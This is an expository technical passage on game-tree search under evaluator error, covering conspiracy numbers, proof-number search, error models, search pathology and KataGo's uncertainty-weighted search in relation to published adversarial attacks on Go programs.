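Vu and colleagues describe this algorithm, too, as not very successful, and cite Schaeffer's 1990 paper. That paper came out before the earliest draft of the two-depth search, so it is not evidence against the algorithm. They also say they know of little analysis or application of the method, so it seems fairer to call it largely untested.

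### Securing the decision

In 1995, Ulf Lorenz, Rottmann and colleagues in Paderborn published controlled conspiracy-number search, which changed what the search is meant to secure. It uses what they call extended conspiracy numbers, which the Chessprogramming wiki defines as the smallest number of leaf scores that must change for the root to prefer another move. In the example tree this number is 1, and the two expansions under B raise it to 2.

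Their search also works from the top down. The root starts with a target, such as a decision that survives any one changed leaf, and the targets for its successors follow from the recursion. Suppose A must not fall to 3 unless at least two leaves change. The opponent may choose either reply, so each reply has to meet the full target of two. After the reply with leaves (7, 6), the program can choose between its moves, so each leaf needs to contribute only one of the two changes. A position that has met its target needs no more search, even if its exact value is still in doubt.

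Lorenz built the method into a chess program, P.ConNerS, whose name stands for Parallel Controlled Conspiracy Number Search. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program tries to search deeply and to guarantee that its result stays the same if one leaf value changes. The wiki compares this to many singular extensions arranged across the whole tree.

P.ConNerS had mixed results. The International Computer Games Association's tournament record, *P.ConNerS*, lists the program with 3 points from 7 games at Paderborn in 1999, where 30 programs took part. A year later it won the tenth Grandmaster Tournament in Lippstadt against human opponents. It lost to Jonathan Speelman but beat the grandmasters Rustem Dautov and Zbyněk Hráček and the former women's world champion Maia Chiburdanidze.

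The victory shows that a search built on conspiracy numbers could play very strong chess. It is much weaker evidence that the program won because it secured its decisions against one error. The program was designed for parallel computers, and Lorenz measured a speedup of about 50 on a cluster of 159 processors. Isolating the effect of the search rule would have required a match between P.ConNerS and an alpha-beta program with the same evaluator and hardware. Its opponents also weren't trained to find positions that it misjudged, as KataGo's adversary was. Lorenz and Burkhard Monien later worked out what a high count guarantees under a particular model of evaluation errors.

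### Using the counts to choose a move

Vu and colleagues tried another use for the counts. They let the program build an ordinary tree and then used the counts to adjust the scores of the moves. Their starting point is that a value with a low conspiracy number is easy to reach, so they treat 1/CN(x) as a rough probability that a position's value will turn out to be x. The adjusted score is the average of x under these weights:

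∫ x/CN(x) dx ÷ ∫ 1/CN(x) dx.

Vu and colleagues set the count at the present value to 1 to avoid dividing by zero. A move whose value could easily fall but hardly rise gets a lower score than minimax would give it. They acknowledge that they chose the weights by intuition, and the weights are not based on how often the evaluator is wrong.

They tested the idea in Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Three players each looked five moves ahead. One used the adjustment with a full five-move minimax tree, one combined a three-move tree with two moves of alpha-beta, and one used alpha-beta alone. Each pair played 40 games from positions taken from the 2015 United States Open, and each player moved first in half of them.

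With one hand-written evaluator, the adjustment made no clear difference, and the full version lost to alpha-beta 19 points to 21. With another, the full version won 28 to 12. Two equally strong players would produce a result that lopsided about once in 60 matches of this length, but Vu and colleagues ran 15 such matches, which makes it more likely that at least one would be this lopsided by chance.

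Vu and colleagues also played the two sets of players against each other, and the advantage disappeared. With the second evaluator, plain alpha-beta scored 59.5 points in 120 games against the three players using the first evaluator, while the full conspiracy version scored 50. They conclude that the effect needs further study. The comparison also favored their method because it fixed search depth rather than time. Calculating the counts requires a full minimax tree, and alpha-beta could search deeper in the same time.

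According to Vu and colleagues, Khalid and colleagues (2015) had suggested that a program could use changes in the counts from move to move to identify critical positions, where it might change its strategy, take a gamble or resign early. This is less demanding than using the counts to choose a move, because they only have to indicate when the current judgement has become fragile.

### Proof-number search

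Proof-number search, the most successful descendant of conspiracy numbers, uses no evaluator. Victor Allis, van der Meulen and Jaap van den Herik described it in 1994. It is used to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move can force a win, and every position in its tree is a proved yes, a proved no or unknown. Charles Elkan's 1989 paper *Conspiracy Numbers and Caching for Searching And/Or Trees and Theorem-Proving* had already applied conspiracy numbers to trees of this kind for automatic theorem proving.

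With only two possible answers, each position needs only two counts. The proof number is the smallest number of unknown leaves that must turn out to be wins to prove the position a win. The disproof number is the smallest number that must turn out not to be wins to prove it a failure. Both numbers are 1 for an unknown leaf. A proved win has a proof number of 0 and an infinite disproof number, and a proved failure has the reverse. The rules for combining them are the same as before. Where the player trying to win is to move, the position's proof number is the smallest of its children's proof numbers, and its disproof number is the sum of their disproof numbers. Where the opponent is to move, the two rules swap.

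Suppose the leaf that scored 8 in the example tree is now a proved win and the other seven leaves are unknown. A has a proof number of 2 because it needs one winning leaf after each of the opponent's two replies. B has a proof number of 1 because one reply already leads to a win and the other needs one winning leaf. Disproving A requires showing that both leaves after one of the replies are not wins, so its disproof number is 2. B's disproof number is also 2, because only the reply with two unknown leaves can still disprove it. The root needs only one winning move, so its proof number is 1, but disproving it requires disproving both A and B, so its disproof number is 4.

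The search starts at the root and takes the move with the smallest proof number, here B. Where the opponent is to move, it takes the reply with the smallest disproof number, which leads to the two unknown leaves under B. It expands one of them and updates the counts. If that leaf is a win, the root is proved; otherwise, three of the four leaves required for a disproof remain.

The method first searches parts of the tree where one side has few options, since those are the quickest to settle. It avoids the extra computation that fine-grained scores require. Vu and colleagues describe it as very successful at solving games and mention its role in solving checkers, a result Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007. Other researchers have adapted it to tsume-shogi, mating problems in Japanese chess.

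A proved win is safe from the kind of exploitation that defeated KataGo, because no learned or hand-written score enters the proof. But the search has to reach the end of the game in every line the proof needs. As Vu and colleagues point out, the search can solve endgames but cannot choose a move in the opening or middlegame, where most of the leaves would still be unknown.

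## The Lorenz–Monien error model: when a high count protects a decision

A program that can't search to the end of the game has to trust its leaf scores. A conspiracy number is the number of those scores that would have to be wrong, but it doesn't give the probability that they are. In 2002, Ulf Lorenz and Burkhard Monien worked out that probability for a simple model of evaluation errors. They published a journal version, *Error analysis in minimax trees*, in 2004.

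### Strategies that share no leaf

In the model, each leaf is truly either a win or a loss for the program, and the evaluator misclassifies it with a small probability ε, independently of the other leaves. The program backs up the scores by minimax, and Lorenz and Monien ask how often the root value is wrong.

The answer depends on the number of separate ways to prove the true value. A strategy for the program picks one move wherever the program is to move and includes every reply by the opponent. If all its leaves are wins, it proves the root is a win. Two strategies are leaf-disjoint if they share no leaves, so a single wrong score can spoil only one of them. If the root is a loss, the same definitions apply to the opponent's strategies.

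The example tree for conspiracy numbers contains two leaf-disjoint strategies that prove a root value of at least 5. Both play move A, after which one reply leads to leaves scored 6, 5 and 5, and the other to leaves scored 7 and 6. One strategy uses the 6 under the first reply and the 7 under the second. The other uses a 5 under the first reply and the 6 under the second. A third strategy would need a third leaf under the second reply, which has only two. The conspiracy number for bringing the root down to 4 is also 2.

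Lorenz (2000), in *Controlled Conspiracy Number Search*, his doctoral thesis, treats the two counts together. In a tree with win-or-loss values they are equal, which follows by induction from the leaves upwards:

- A leaf scored as a win provides one winning strategy, and a leaf scored as a loss provides none.
- When the program is to move, each strategy uses only one of the moves, and strategies that start with different moves can't share a leaf. The counts for the moves therefore add up.
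- When the opponent is to move, each strategy needs a plan for every reply, so the reply with the fewest plans sets the limit. The program can always reach that limit by combining one unused plan from each reply.

The number of leaves that must change to turn the win into a loss follows the same rules: one or zero at a leaf, the sum of the children's counts where the program moves, and the minimum of them where the opponent moves. The two counts are equal at the leaves, so they are equal at the root. Finished games are an exception, because their conspiracy number is infinite. With more than two values, the argument also works if every score at or above a chosen level counts as a win.

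### How much protection the count gives

Lorenz and Monien proved that search is useful in this model if and only if at least two leaf-disjoint strategies prove the root value. With n such strategies, the error at the root shrinks in proportion to εⁿ as the leaf error ε becomes small. Halving the leaf error roughly halves the root error if there is one strategy, but divides it by about eight if there are three.

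Suppose each of three leaf-disjoint strategies has four leaves and proves a win, and each leaf score independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that errors spoil a given strategy is at most 4 percent. Because the strategies share no leaves, the chance that errors spoil all three is at most 0.04³, or about 0.00006.

The "only if" in the theorem is about orders of magnitude. If the program has one winning move and one losing move, there is only one winning strategy. Minimax gives the root the wrong value only if the evaluator scores the winning move as a loss and the losing move correctly. With a leaf error of 1 percent, this happens 0.99 percent of the time, so search reduces the error only slightly.

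P.ConNerS protects the decision as well as the value by requiring several leaf-disjoint strategies for the lower bound on its chosen move and for the upper bound on every rival move. With 30 rivals, 31 bounds could fail. Suppose each strategy has four leaves and fails with probability at most 0.04. With two strategies per bound, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most 31 × 0.04², or about 5 percent. With three, it is at most 0.2 percent.

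The theorem counts strategies in the tree of true values, but the program has only the evaluator's scores. In a lost position with a hundred moves, each leading directly to a leaf, the opponent's proof needs all hundred leaves, so the opponent has only one winning strategy. With a leaf error of 1 percent, there is about an 8 percent chance that the evaluator scores three or more of the losing moves as wins. The program would then count at least three leaf-disjoint winning strategies in a lost position. A wide search can therefore produce a high count by chance, just as it can produce an inflated score.

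### Games with dice

*Error Propagation in Game Trees* (Doerr and Lorenz, 2006) extended the analysis to trees with many values and to chance nodes, where a die roll determines what happens next. Leaf-disjoint strategies still guarantee robustness against leaf errors. But a tree with chance nodes can also be robust without such strategies, because averaging over the rolls can have an effect similar to adding strategies.

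In a game with dice, the number of leaf-disjoint strategies can understate how well a value is protected against evaluator errors. Suppose a roll has three equally likely outcomes, all wins worth 1, and the program must decide whether the position is worth at least 0.5. Every strategy must include all three outcomes, so there is only one leaf-disjoint strategy. If the evaluator scores one of the wins as 0, the average is still 0.67. It takes two errors to bring the average below 0.5, which has a probability of about 0.03 percent when the leaf error rate is 1 percent.

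### When deeper search makes the error worse

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that in the early 1980s Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently discovered a class of games in which deeper minimax search consistently leads to worse decisions. Plaat describes this search pathology as rare in practice.

*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) shows how searching one move ahead can be less accurate than scoring a position directly. Suppose each position allows two moves and the evaluator is wrong with probability e. If both moves win, minimax gets the position wrong only when both scores are wrong, which has probability e². If only one wins, the probability is e(1 − e). If both lose, a single wrong score makes the position look won, so the probability is 1 − (1 − e)². With e at 10 percent, the three errors are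 1, 9 and 19 percent, so scoring the position directly is better only when both moves lose. Any game that both sides can win contains positions of this kind.

The effect of searching further depends on how many good replies the opponent has. If each losing move allows two winning replies, the opponent has two leaf-disjoint strategies and the error falls to about 2 percent. If each allows only one, the opponent has a single strategy, and an error at any of its leaves can make the root value wrong. As long as this pattern continues, the number of leaves in that strategy doubles with every two further moves, and for small e the root error roughly doubles too.

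Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found pathology in a game that Judea Pearl invented to study search efficiency. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns dividing it into equal parts and keeping one, and the last remaining square decides who wins. The evaluator counts the favourable squares and becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, but deeper search still made decisions worse.

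In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) compared Pearl's game with a variant called the N-game, in which neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. The table gives the percentage of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, with seven moves left and five options at each turn. Each figure comes from 3,200 simulated games, and guessing would score 50 percent.

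| Search depth | Pearl's game | N-game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 55.9 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |

Nau also proved that pathology is unavoidable if positions allow enough moves and the evaluator meets two conditions. It must have some minimum chance of giving any position its top score, and that chance must depend only to a limited extent on the other scores at the same depth. Deeper search then makes it increasingly likely that every move at the root receives the top score, leaving the program to choose at random.

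Nau reports Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra level of search to prevent pathology. Pearl also found that pathology disappears if some lines end early, since the search then reaches reliable results at shallow depths.

Zuckerman and colleagues describe a large study in which pathology was more common when positions allowed more moves, when the evaluator used fewer distinct values, and when neighbouring positions were less alike. In chess endgame databases, between 5.5 and 9.2 percent of positions were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. In the African board game Kalah, pathology occurred throughout the game if positions allowed enough moves.

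The theorem suggests one reason why similar neighbours help. If wins tend to occur together, a won position will often have several winning moves and therefore several leaf-disjoint strategies. This benefit comes from similarity in the true values, and similar errors can defeat all those strategies at once. However, Zuckerman and colleagues cite an experiment on the king and rook against king endgame in which shared errors did no such harm. Deeper search could make the values less accurate and still improve the choice of moves, because the evaluator's bias was similar across the leaves and preserved the order of the moves.

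### Error-minimising minimax

One response to pathology was to replace minimax with another backup rule. Nau treated each score as an independent probability of winning and combined the probabilities by multiplication. In the pathological games, this produced more correct decisions than minimax at the same depth. But in a tournament of 3,200 games, it won only marginally more than minimax. Althöfer (1988) outlined a proof that the generalised backup rules of the time were no better at correcting errors than minimax.

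Wilson and colleagues kept minimax but let the program discard the result of a deeper search. Their method, error-minimising minimax, records a value and an estimated error probability at every position. It compares the value found by search with the evaluator's direct score for that position. If the two disagree, it keeps the one with the lower estimated error. If they agree, it keeps the value and the lower error estimate.

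In Lorenz and Monien's example, the program has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every score has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Both replies to the first move score as wins for the program. The searched value is wrong if either score is wrong, which gives an error of 19 percent, so the method uses the move's direct score instead, with its 10 percent error. The second move scores as a loss with an error of 9 percent. The root therefore scores as a win, which is wrong only if both moves really lose. The probability of that is 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1 percent. Without the direct score, the error would be 17.3 percent.

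Wilson and colleagues tested error-minimising minimax on 10,000 instances of Pearl's game, using an artificial evaluator that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Ordinary minimax and the multiplication rule got worse as they searched deeper, but error-minimising minimax did not. With a more natural evaluator, it still beat minimax but did slightly worse than the multiplication rule. Zuckerman and colleagues later found that it also beat minimax in Kalah when pathology was strong.

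The method has to search the whole tree to calculate the errors, and Wilson and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent of alpha-beta pruning. Alpha-beta would search deeper in the same time, which would give it a serious advantage in a game without much pathology. The error estimates also assume that mistakes are independent. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions after it, so the calculated errors can be far too low.

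### One cause can spoil every strategy

The protection from leaf-disjoint strategies depends on the same assumption. In the earlier calculation, independent errors had at most a 0.006 percent chance of spoiling all three strategies. Suppose a shared cause, such as the misjudged ring in the cyclic attack on KataGo, has a 0.5 percent chance of spoiling all three. The total risk is then at least 0.5 percent, about 80 times the earlier bound. A fourth strategy that depended on the same judgement would reduce the risk from independent errors to almost nothing but leave the 0.5 percent unchanged.

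A more useful count would treat strategies that rely on the same judgement as a single strategy. If three strategies depend on a ring of stones surviving, and a fourth works even if the opponent captures it, there are two independent ways to win. Counting this way requires information about which errors tend to occur together, which the leaf scores don't contain.

### What the count means against an attacker

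If an attacker had to corrupt each leaf separately, the conspiracy number would be the minimum number of leaves to corrupt. But an opponent in a game can't alter the scores. It has to find positions whose scores are already wrong, perhaps by testing many positions on a copy of the program.

If errors are independent, a high count of leaf-disjoint strategies makes it much harder for an attacker to find a position where the decision fails. If a win depends on one strategy with four leaves and a leaf error of 1 percent, the attacker must test at least 25 such positions on average to find one where the strategy fails. The number rises to at least 625 with two leaf-disjoint strategies and to more than 15,000 with three. But if a shared cause makes every strategy fail in 0.5 percent of positions, about 200 tests are enough, however high the count is. An attacker that understands the cause can try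 to recreate it in every game, as KataGo's adversary did with rings.

An attacker could also exploit a program whose decisions are usually well protected by steering the game towards positions where the count is low. When only one strategy holds, a single misjudged leaf is enough to change the decision. Lorenz (2006) used the error analysis in this way against fallible opponents. His program knew the true value of every position from a database, but still searched ahead for positions where the shape of the tree made the correct reply hard to find. He reports encouraging results.

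## KataGo's uncertainty-weighted search

Lorenz and Monien's model gives every leaf the same chance of being wrong. A neural evaluator is more reliable in some positions than in others, and KataGo has used this since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021. Its network predicts the likely error in its own score, and the search gives less weight to scores with a large predicted error. Other parts of KataGo's search also adjust for uncertain scores, but measure uncertainty differently.

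### Weighting by predicted error

The network learns to predict its own errors from games it plays against itself. One output, the short-term value, forecasts the search's evaluations over the next few turns. Another output learns to predict the squared difference between this forecast and the search's actual evaluations. If the forecast is often far off during capturing fights, for example, the network learns to predict a large error in such fights.

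KataGo calls each simulation a playout. In ordinary MCTS, every playout counts equally in the averages of the nodes above it, but KataGo gives less weight to a playout whose leaf has a high predicted error. Suppose three playouts of a move estimate the chance of winning at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, with predicted errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.60. If each playout's weight is one divided by its predicted error, the weights are 3.3, 10 and 10, and the average falls to 0.51 because the 0.9 estimate has a seventh of the total weight instead of a third.

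If the predicted errors are accurate and the actual errors are independent, the most precise average divides by the square of the predicted error, which would give 0.47. KataGo's official settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, uses the milder rule by default, with an exponent of 1. This loses little precision in the example, where the standard deviation of the average is 0.111 with equal weights, 0.074 with the milder rule and 0.069 with the squares.

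The milder rule also does less damage when a predicted error is too small. Suppose the 0.9 is wrong but has a predicted error of 0.05. It then gets half the total weight and raises the average to 0.675, compared with a plain average of 0.60. Dividing by the squares of the predicted errors would raise it to 0.75. An attacker therefore does best with positions that the network overrates while predicting a small error. These are rarer than overrated positions in general, but they influence the decision more than they would in an ordinary search.

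### Exploring where values vary

Version 1.9.0 also made the search's bonus for less-searched moves depend on how much the values found below a position vary. According to *gtp_example.cfg*, the program explores more when these values vary more and less when they vary less. It initially assumes a standard deviation of 0.40 and adjusts this as it runs more playouts.

In the earlier example of two moves, the move with the lower average got the next simulation because its larger bonus raised its total to about 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the other move. If the values vary so little that the program halves both bonuses, the totals become 0.57 and 0.58, and the other move gets the next simulation.

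This could work against KataGo in the ring attack. As long as almost every leaf scores about 99 percent, the values hardly vary and the bonus is small, so the search may take even longer to first visit a capturing move with a low prior. Once a few leaves beyond the capture are scored as losses, the values vary more and the search widens, which can help it find the refutation faster.

Weighting has a similar limitation, because it can only act on leaves that the search has reached. In the June 2021 forum thread *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, Wu, posting as lightvector, made the same point about a feature that lets users add a bonus for particular moves. Even a huge bonus has no effect until the move gets at least one playout. He also noted that a wider search at the root, which KataGo uses by default for analysis but not for play, finds some moves that the program would otherwise miss.

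### Correcting errors that recur

Go positions often contain the same local fight in many parts of the tree, with different moves played elsewhere on the board. If the network misjudges the fight, an ordinary search has to correct the mistake separately in each branch. KataGo's bias correction uses errors found in one branch to adjust scores in others. It groups positions by the local pattern of stones and compares the network's first score for each position with the average score from the search below it. If the first scores for a pattern tend to be too high, the search lowers the score of the next position with that pattern.

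Suppose three positions share a pattern and the network first scores them at 0.70, 0.66 and 0.74, but further search lowers the scores to 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52. The first scores were too high by 0.20 on average. The default setting removes 45 percent of this observed bias, so a fourth position with the same pattern and a first score of 0.72 would be lowered to 0.63. Another default gives more weight to observations backed by more search, but less than proportionally, so one with a hundred visits would count about fifty times as much as one with a single visit.

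The forum announcement *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* describes a search addition, apparently uncertainty weighting, that gained around 20 to 60 Elo with many networks and settings. A player with a 60-Elo advantage should score about 59 percent.

The bias correction directly targets correlated errors, meaning mistakes that many leaves share. But it can only correct a mistake after the search has exposed it, and a ring can take more than a hundred moves to lose. The correction also relies on local patterns, while the ring covers much of the board. Two positions with the same ring in danger may count as different patterns because the latest moves were in different places. The correction would probably help most near the end of the trap, when the search has already found the capture in one line and the same mistake remains in others.

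### Choosing the final move

AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. KataGo can instead play a move with fewer visits and a better value, using a lower confidence bound, which is the move's average value minus a penalty for the uncertainty in that average. In *gtp_example.cfg*, the penalty is five standard deviations by default, and a move is eligible only if it has at least 15 percent as many visits as the most visited move.

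Suppose move A has 1,000 visits and an average of 0.55, and the standard deviation of that average is 0.006. Its lower bound is 0.52. Move B has 200 visits and an average of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its lower bound is 0.55 and KataGo plays B. If B's standard deviation were 0.02, its lower bound would be 0.50 and KataGo would play A. A third move with 100 visits would not be eligible, however high its average.

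The rule protects against moves that look good because of a few lucky playouts. It does much less against a shared error, because the standard deviation is calculated from the differences between playouts. If all the leaves under a move are misjudged in the same way, their values vary little and the penalty is close to zero. A move that lets the opponent capture the ring can therefore have a high average and a high lower bound.

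Even a moderate correlation between leaf errors weakens the protection considerably. If the correlation is 0.25, the average of 200 leaves is about seven times as uncertain as it would be if the errors were independent. A penalty of five standard deviations, calculated by assuming independence, is therefore only about 0.7 true standard deviations.

### The gain in strength

KataGo's *Releases*, the official notes on each version, estimate that version 1.9.0 was about 75 Elo stronger than version 1.8.2 with the same recent networks. A player with that advantage should score about 61 percent. Version 1.9.0 introduced error weighting and variance-scaled exploration together, so the estimate doesn't separate their effects, and some of the gain may come from better parameter settings. The notes suggest that older or smaller networks might get half of the gain, but nobody had tested this. The gain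 may be smaller for them because some older networks had no error prediction to use.

Allowing for uncertainty therefore did not weaken KataGo. The error prediction is another output of a network the search already runs, so it adds little computation. The prediction also helps in ordinary games, because the network often scores positions in the middle of a fight, where a little more search would change the score.

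The gain is weak evidence of how well the program resists an attacker. By Wang and colleagues' extrapolation for ordinary play, 75 Elo is about what 40 percent more visits would add. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used more than 2,000 times as many visits, so the new features would have to help far more against rings than they do in ordinary play to make much difference.

### What the error prediction can learn

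KataGo trains its error prediction on targets from its own searches. If the network and the search make the same mistake, the gap between their scores is small, and the network learns to predict a small error. The prediction therefore measures how much a little more search tends to change the score, rather than how far the score is from the truth.

The ring attack develops too slowly for a target based on short-term error. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo often stays confident of winning until one move before the capture. Fifty moves earlier, a search of the next few turns would have agreed with the network. In some games KataGo's estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss, so the short-term error may well be large near the end, but by then it may be too late to save the ring.

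A target based on the game's final result would cover a longer period, but it would be noisier because it would include the effects of every later mistake. It might not reveal the problem either. Both sides use the same network in self-play, so if neither detects the danger to the ring, the opponent may never capture it, and the final result would then match the false score.

The passing attack shows a different gap in the training data. Two passes end the game, so the short-term target would have revealed KataGo's mistake immediately if such positions had been common in self-play. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against KataGo without search, and KataGo lost 247 of them by passing. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86. Wang and colleagues suggest that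 these games were very different from those in KataGo's training.

A neural network could detect the mistake. Shortly before the end of the game, the adversary's network, which had trained on such games, predicted the final score with a typical error of under 2 points, compared with about 223 points for KataGo's network. The adversary's network put its chance of winning at 98.6 percent, and the actual figure was 98.8 percent.

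KataGo's error prediction comes from the same network as its score and is trained on the same games. Both can be wrong in a position unlike any in those games, and the training doesn't make the network predict a large error by default when a position is unfamiliar. Adding such positions to the training data could improve the error prediction. In the 2021 thread, lightvector described how to do this for blind spots in standard corner openings by starting self-play games from positions that users supplied. But training on those games would also make the score more accurate, leaving less for the uncertainty weighting to correct.

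Even an accurate error prediction would do little if it were the same for every leaf under a move, because equal weights don't change an average. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 leaves lay beyond the capture and the plain average was 98.9 percent. If the network correctly predicted an error of 0.02 for those 10 and 0.3 for the rest, each of the 10 would count fifteen times as much as any other leaf, but the average would only fall to 97.6 percent.

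This argument doesn't include a measurement of the predicted error in ring positions, but one would be fairly easy to make. Since version 1.12, KataGo has output the network's estimates of its own short-term error for any position it analyses. Wang and colleagues published many of the game records, so a researcher could check whether the predicted error rises while the ring can still be saved.

### Whether the attacked programs used these features

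It is unclear whether the KataGo programs that lost to the cyclic attack used these features. The question hardly matters for the games without search, which had no playouts to weight. In the other games, the programs could have used them, since version 1.9.0 came out more than a year before Wang and colleagues published the attack. Their description of MCTS uses plain averages, but they present it as a review of the basic algorithm, so it doesn't show how they configured KataGo.

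The researchers ran most of their games with KataGo's "match" command. They ran the rest, including the games at ten million visits, with its "gtp" command, which uses a standard text interface for Go programs. The file *gtp_example.cfg*, which applies to "gtp", lists error weighting, bias correction and the lower confidence bound as on by default. If the researchers' version had the same defaults and they left them alone, KataGo was using all three when it lost 72 percent of its games at ten million visits. That would show that the features don't stop the attack, but not whether KataGo would have lost more often without them. The file doesn't show the defaults for "match", which produced most of the results.

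The attack also worked against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the research team. The team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games against it. The program's settings are unknown too, but the result makes it less likely that the weakness depended on an unusual configuration.

Tseng and colleagues' attack on the May 2024 network gives better evidence about error weighting, because the attacker learned to beat a victim that used it. It is uncertain whether weighting made the attack harder to learn, since the earlier attacks had different victims and training histories. A fair test would train two attackers against the same network, one with weighting turned on in the victim's search and one with it turned off, and compare how much training each attacker needed.

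Other settings can determine whether an attack works at all. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the work on these attacks, describes an adversary that passes in the first few moves. When KataGo plays White, it could win at once by passing in reply, because White gets extra points for moving second. A default setting stops KataGo from ending the game this way, and switching it off defeats the adversary.

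A default setting in *gtp_example.cfg* could help the ring attack. To make play more pleasant for human opponents, KataGo cuts its search to 40 percent of the usual amount when its estimated chance of winning is very high, with a threshold of 0.95. The file recommends removing this setting for controlled matches. If an operator leaves it in, a limit of 500 visits falls to about 200 while KataGo is overconfident about the ring, so the false score reduces the search that might have corrected it.

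## Epistemic Monte Carlo tree search and pessimistic backups

KataGo's lower confidence bound measures how much the leaf scores under a move differ, so an error shared by all the leaves adds almost no penalty. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates the network's epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge, at each leaf and carries that estimate up the tree without assuming that errors cancel. Oren and colleagues designed the method to help programs explore, but reversing one sign makes the search avoid positions where this uncertainty is high.

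### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

The network scores each leaf as usual. The method also gives each score a variance, which represents how much the score could vary between evaluators that fit the same training data.

To estimate this variance, the program first measures how new the position is. It can count how often the position came up in training or use random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of another that has fixed random weights. The copy should be accurate only on familiar inputs. A familiar position can still lead to unfamiliar ones, so the main network also learns to predict the uncertainty further ahead. The program uses the larger of the two estimates.

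The search then passes the variance back along the path to the root. At each step,

variance here = variance of the predicted reward + γ² × variance one step later,

where γ is the factor by which the program discounts later rewards. In a board game with known rules and no discounting, the reward term is zero and γ is 1, so the leaf's variance reaches the root unchanged. Where rewards are uncertain too, adding variances assumes independent errors. Oren and colleagues note that neural networks may not satisfy this, and that adding standard deviations gives a safe upper bound. A reward with a deviation of 0.1 and a leaf with a deviation of 0.2 give 0.22 by the first method and 0.30 by the second.

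A similar problem arises when the search averages many simulations of one move, because the same network scored all the leaves and its errors may be correlated. When the errors at 100 leaves each have a standard deviation of 0.15, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.015 if the errors are independent (the variance falls from s² to s²/n) and 0.15 if they are identical (the variance stays at s²).

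Oren and colleagues use a bound that covers both cases. The covariance of two errors can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, so the deviation of an average can't exceed the average of the deviations:

σ(a) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

The bound here is 0.15 no matter how the errors are related. If the correlation between leaves were 0.25, the true figure would be 0.076, about half the bound.

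More search doesn't shrink this bound unless it reaches leaves where the network's estimates are less uncertain. In the earlier ring example, where 10 of 10,000 leaves lay beyond the capture, deviations of 0.02 for those 10 and 0.3 for the rest give a bound of 0.30. Subtracting this bound would lower the move's score from 98.9 percent to about 69 percent, whereas error weighting lowered it only to 97.6 percent.

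### Exploring or avoiding the unknown

While it builds the tree, the search ranks moves by

q(a) + β · σ(a)

in place of the plain average q(a), and adds the usual bonus for neglected moves. A positive β sends it towards moves it is uncertain about. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this makes sense while a program can still gather data: if the uncertain option is bad, the program tries it and finds out. A program that can't gather more data never gets that correction, so it should subtract the uncertainty instead. A program in a match is in much the same position, since it may learn of its mistake only by losing.

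Suppose move A has an average value of 0.70 and a deviation of 0.15, while move B has an average of 0.62 and a deviation of 0.03. An exploring search adds one deviation to each average, scoring A at 0.85 and B at 0.65, so it chooses A. A pessimistic search subtracts one deviation, scoring A at 0.55 and B at 0.59, so it chooses B. Assuming B is worth 0.62, the pessimistic choice is better by 0.12 if A is really worth 0.50 and worse by 0.08 if A is worth 0.70.

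Now suppose A is equally overrated but its stated deviation is only 0.03. It scores 0.67, so the search chooses it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because both moves have the same deviation and lose the same amount. Like KataGo's error weighting, the penalty doesn't correct an evaluator's mistake when the stated uncertainty is low.

Even a good uncertainty estimate might not help against the ring attack once the ring has formed. When KataGo has to decide whether to save its ring, the ring is on the board after either move, so an estimate that is higher for positions with rings would penalise both moves by about the same amount. Pessimism would be more useful earlier, while KataGo can still choose a line in which no ring forms.

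Oren and colleagues prove a guarantee for the exploring version when only the rewards are uncertain and the estimates are unbiased. If β = 1/√δ, the highest optimistic score over all plans is at least the true optimal value with probability 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, β is about 4.5. The proof requires the bound to hold only for the truly best plan. That is not enough for a pessimistic search, which picks the plan with the highest lower bound. If the estimate understates the uncertainty of even one bad plan, the search may pick that plan.

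### The experiments tested exploration

Oren and colleagues propose the pessimistic version but don't test it. All their experiments concern exploration.

In one experiment, the agent had to write code in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and got a reward only for a correct program. The harder of two tasks was to output the input unchanged. Its shortest known solution is six numbers long, one of about 16 million possible sequences of that length. Over 15 runs, two versions of the method solved this task with much less experience than ordinary AlphaZero. The version that judged novelty only by a program's inputs and outputs solved it sooner than the version that tracked the complete state.

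The other main test was Deep Sea, a grid in which the program moves down one row at a time, going left or right. Only one sequence of choices reaches the reward in the far corner, and each step along it carries a small penalty. The table gives the share of runs that reached the reward on a 40-by-40 grid and the average number of steps those runs took to first reach it. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment.

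| Base program | Uncertainty carried up the tree | Uncertainty added only at the root | No uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 10,539 steps (94%) | 22,801 steps (91%) | never (0%) |
| MuZero | 14,339 steps (100%) | 29,945 steps (57%) | never (0%) |
| MuZero trained to predict the grid | 15,241 steps (95%) | 22,497 steps (85%) | never (0%) |

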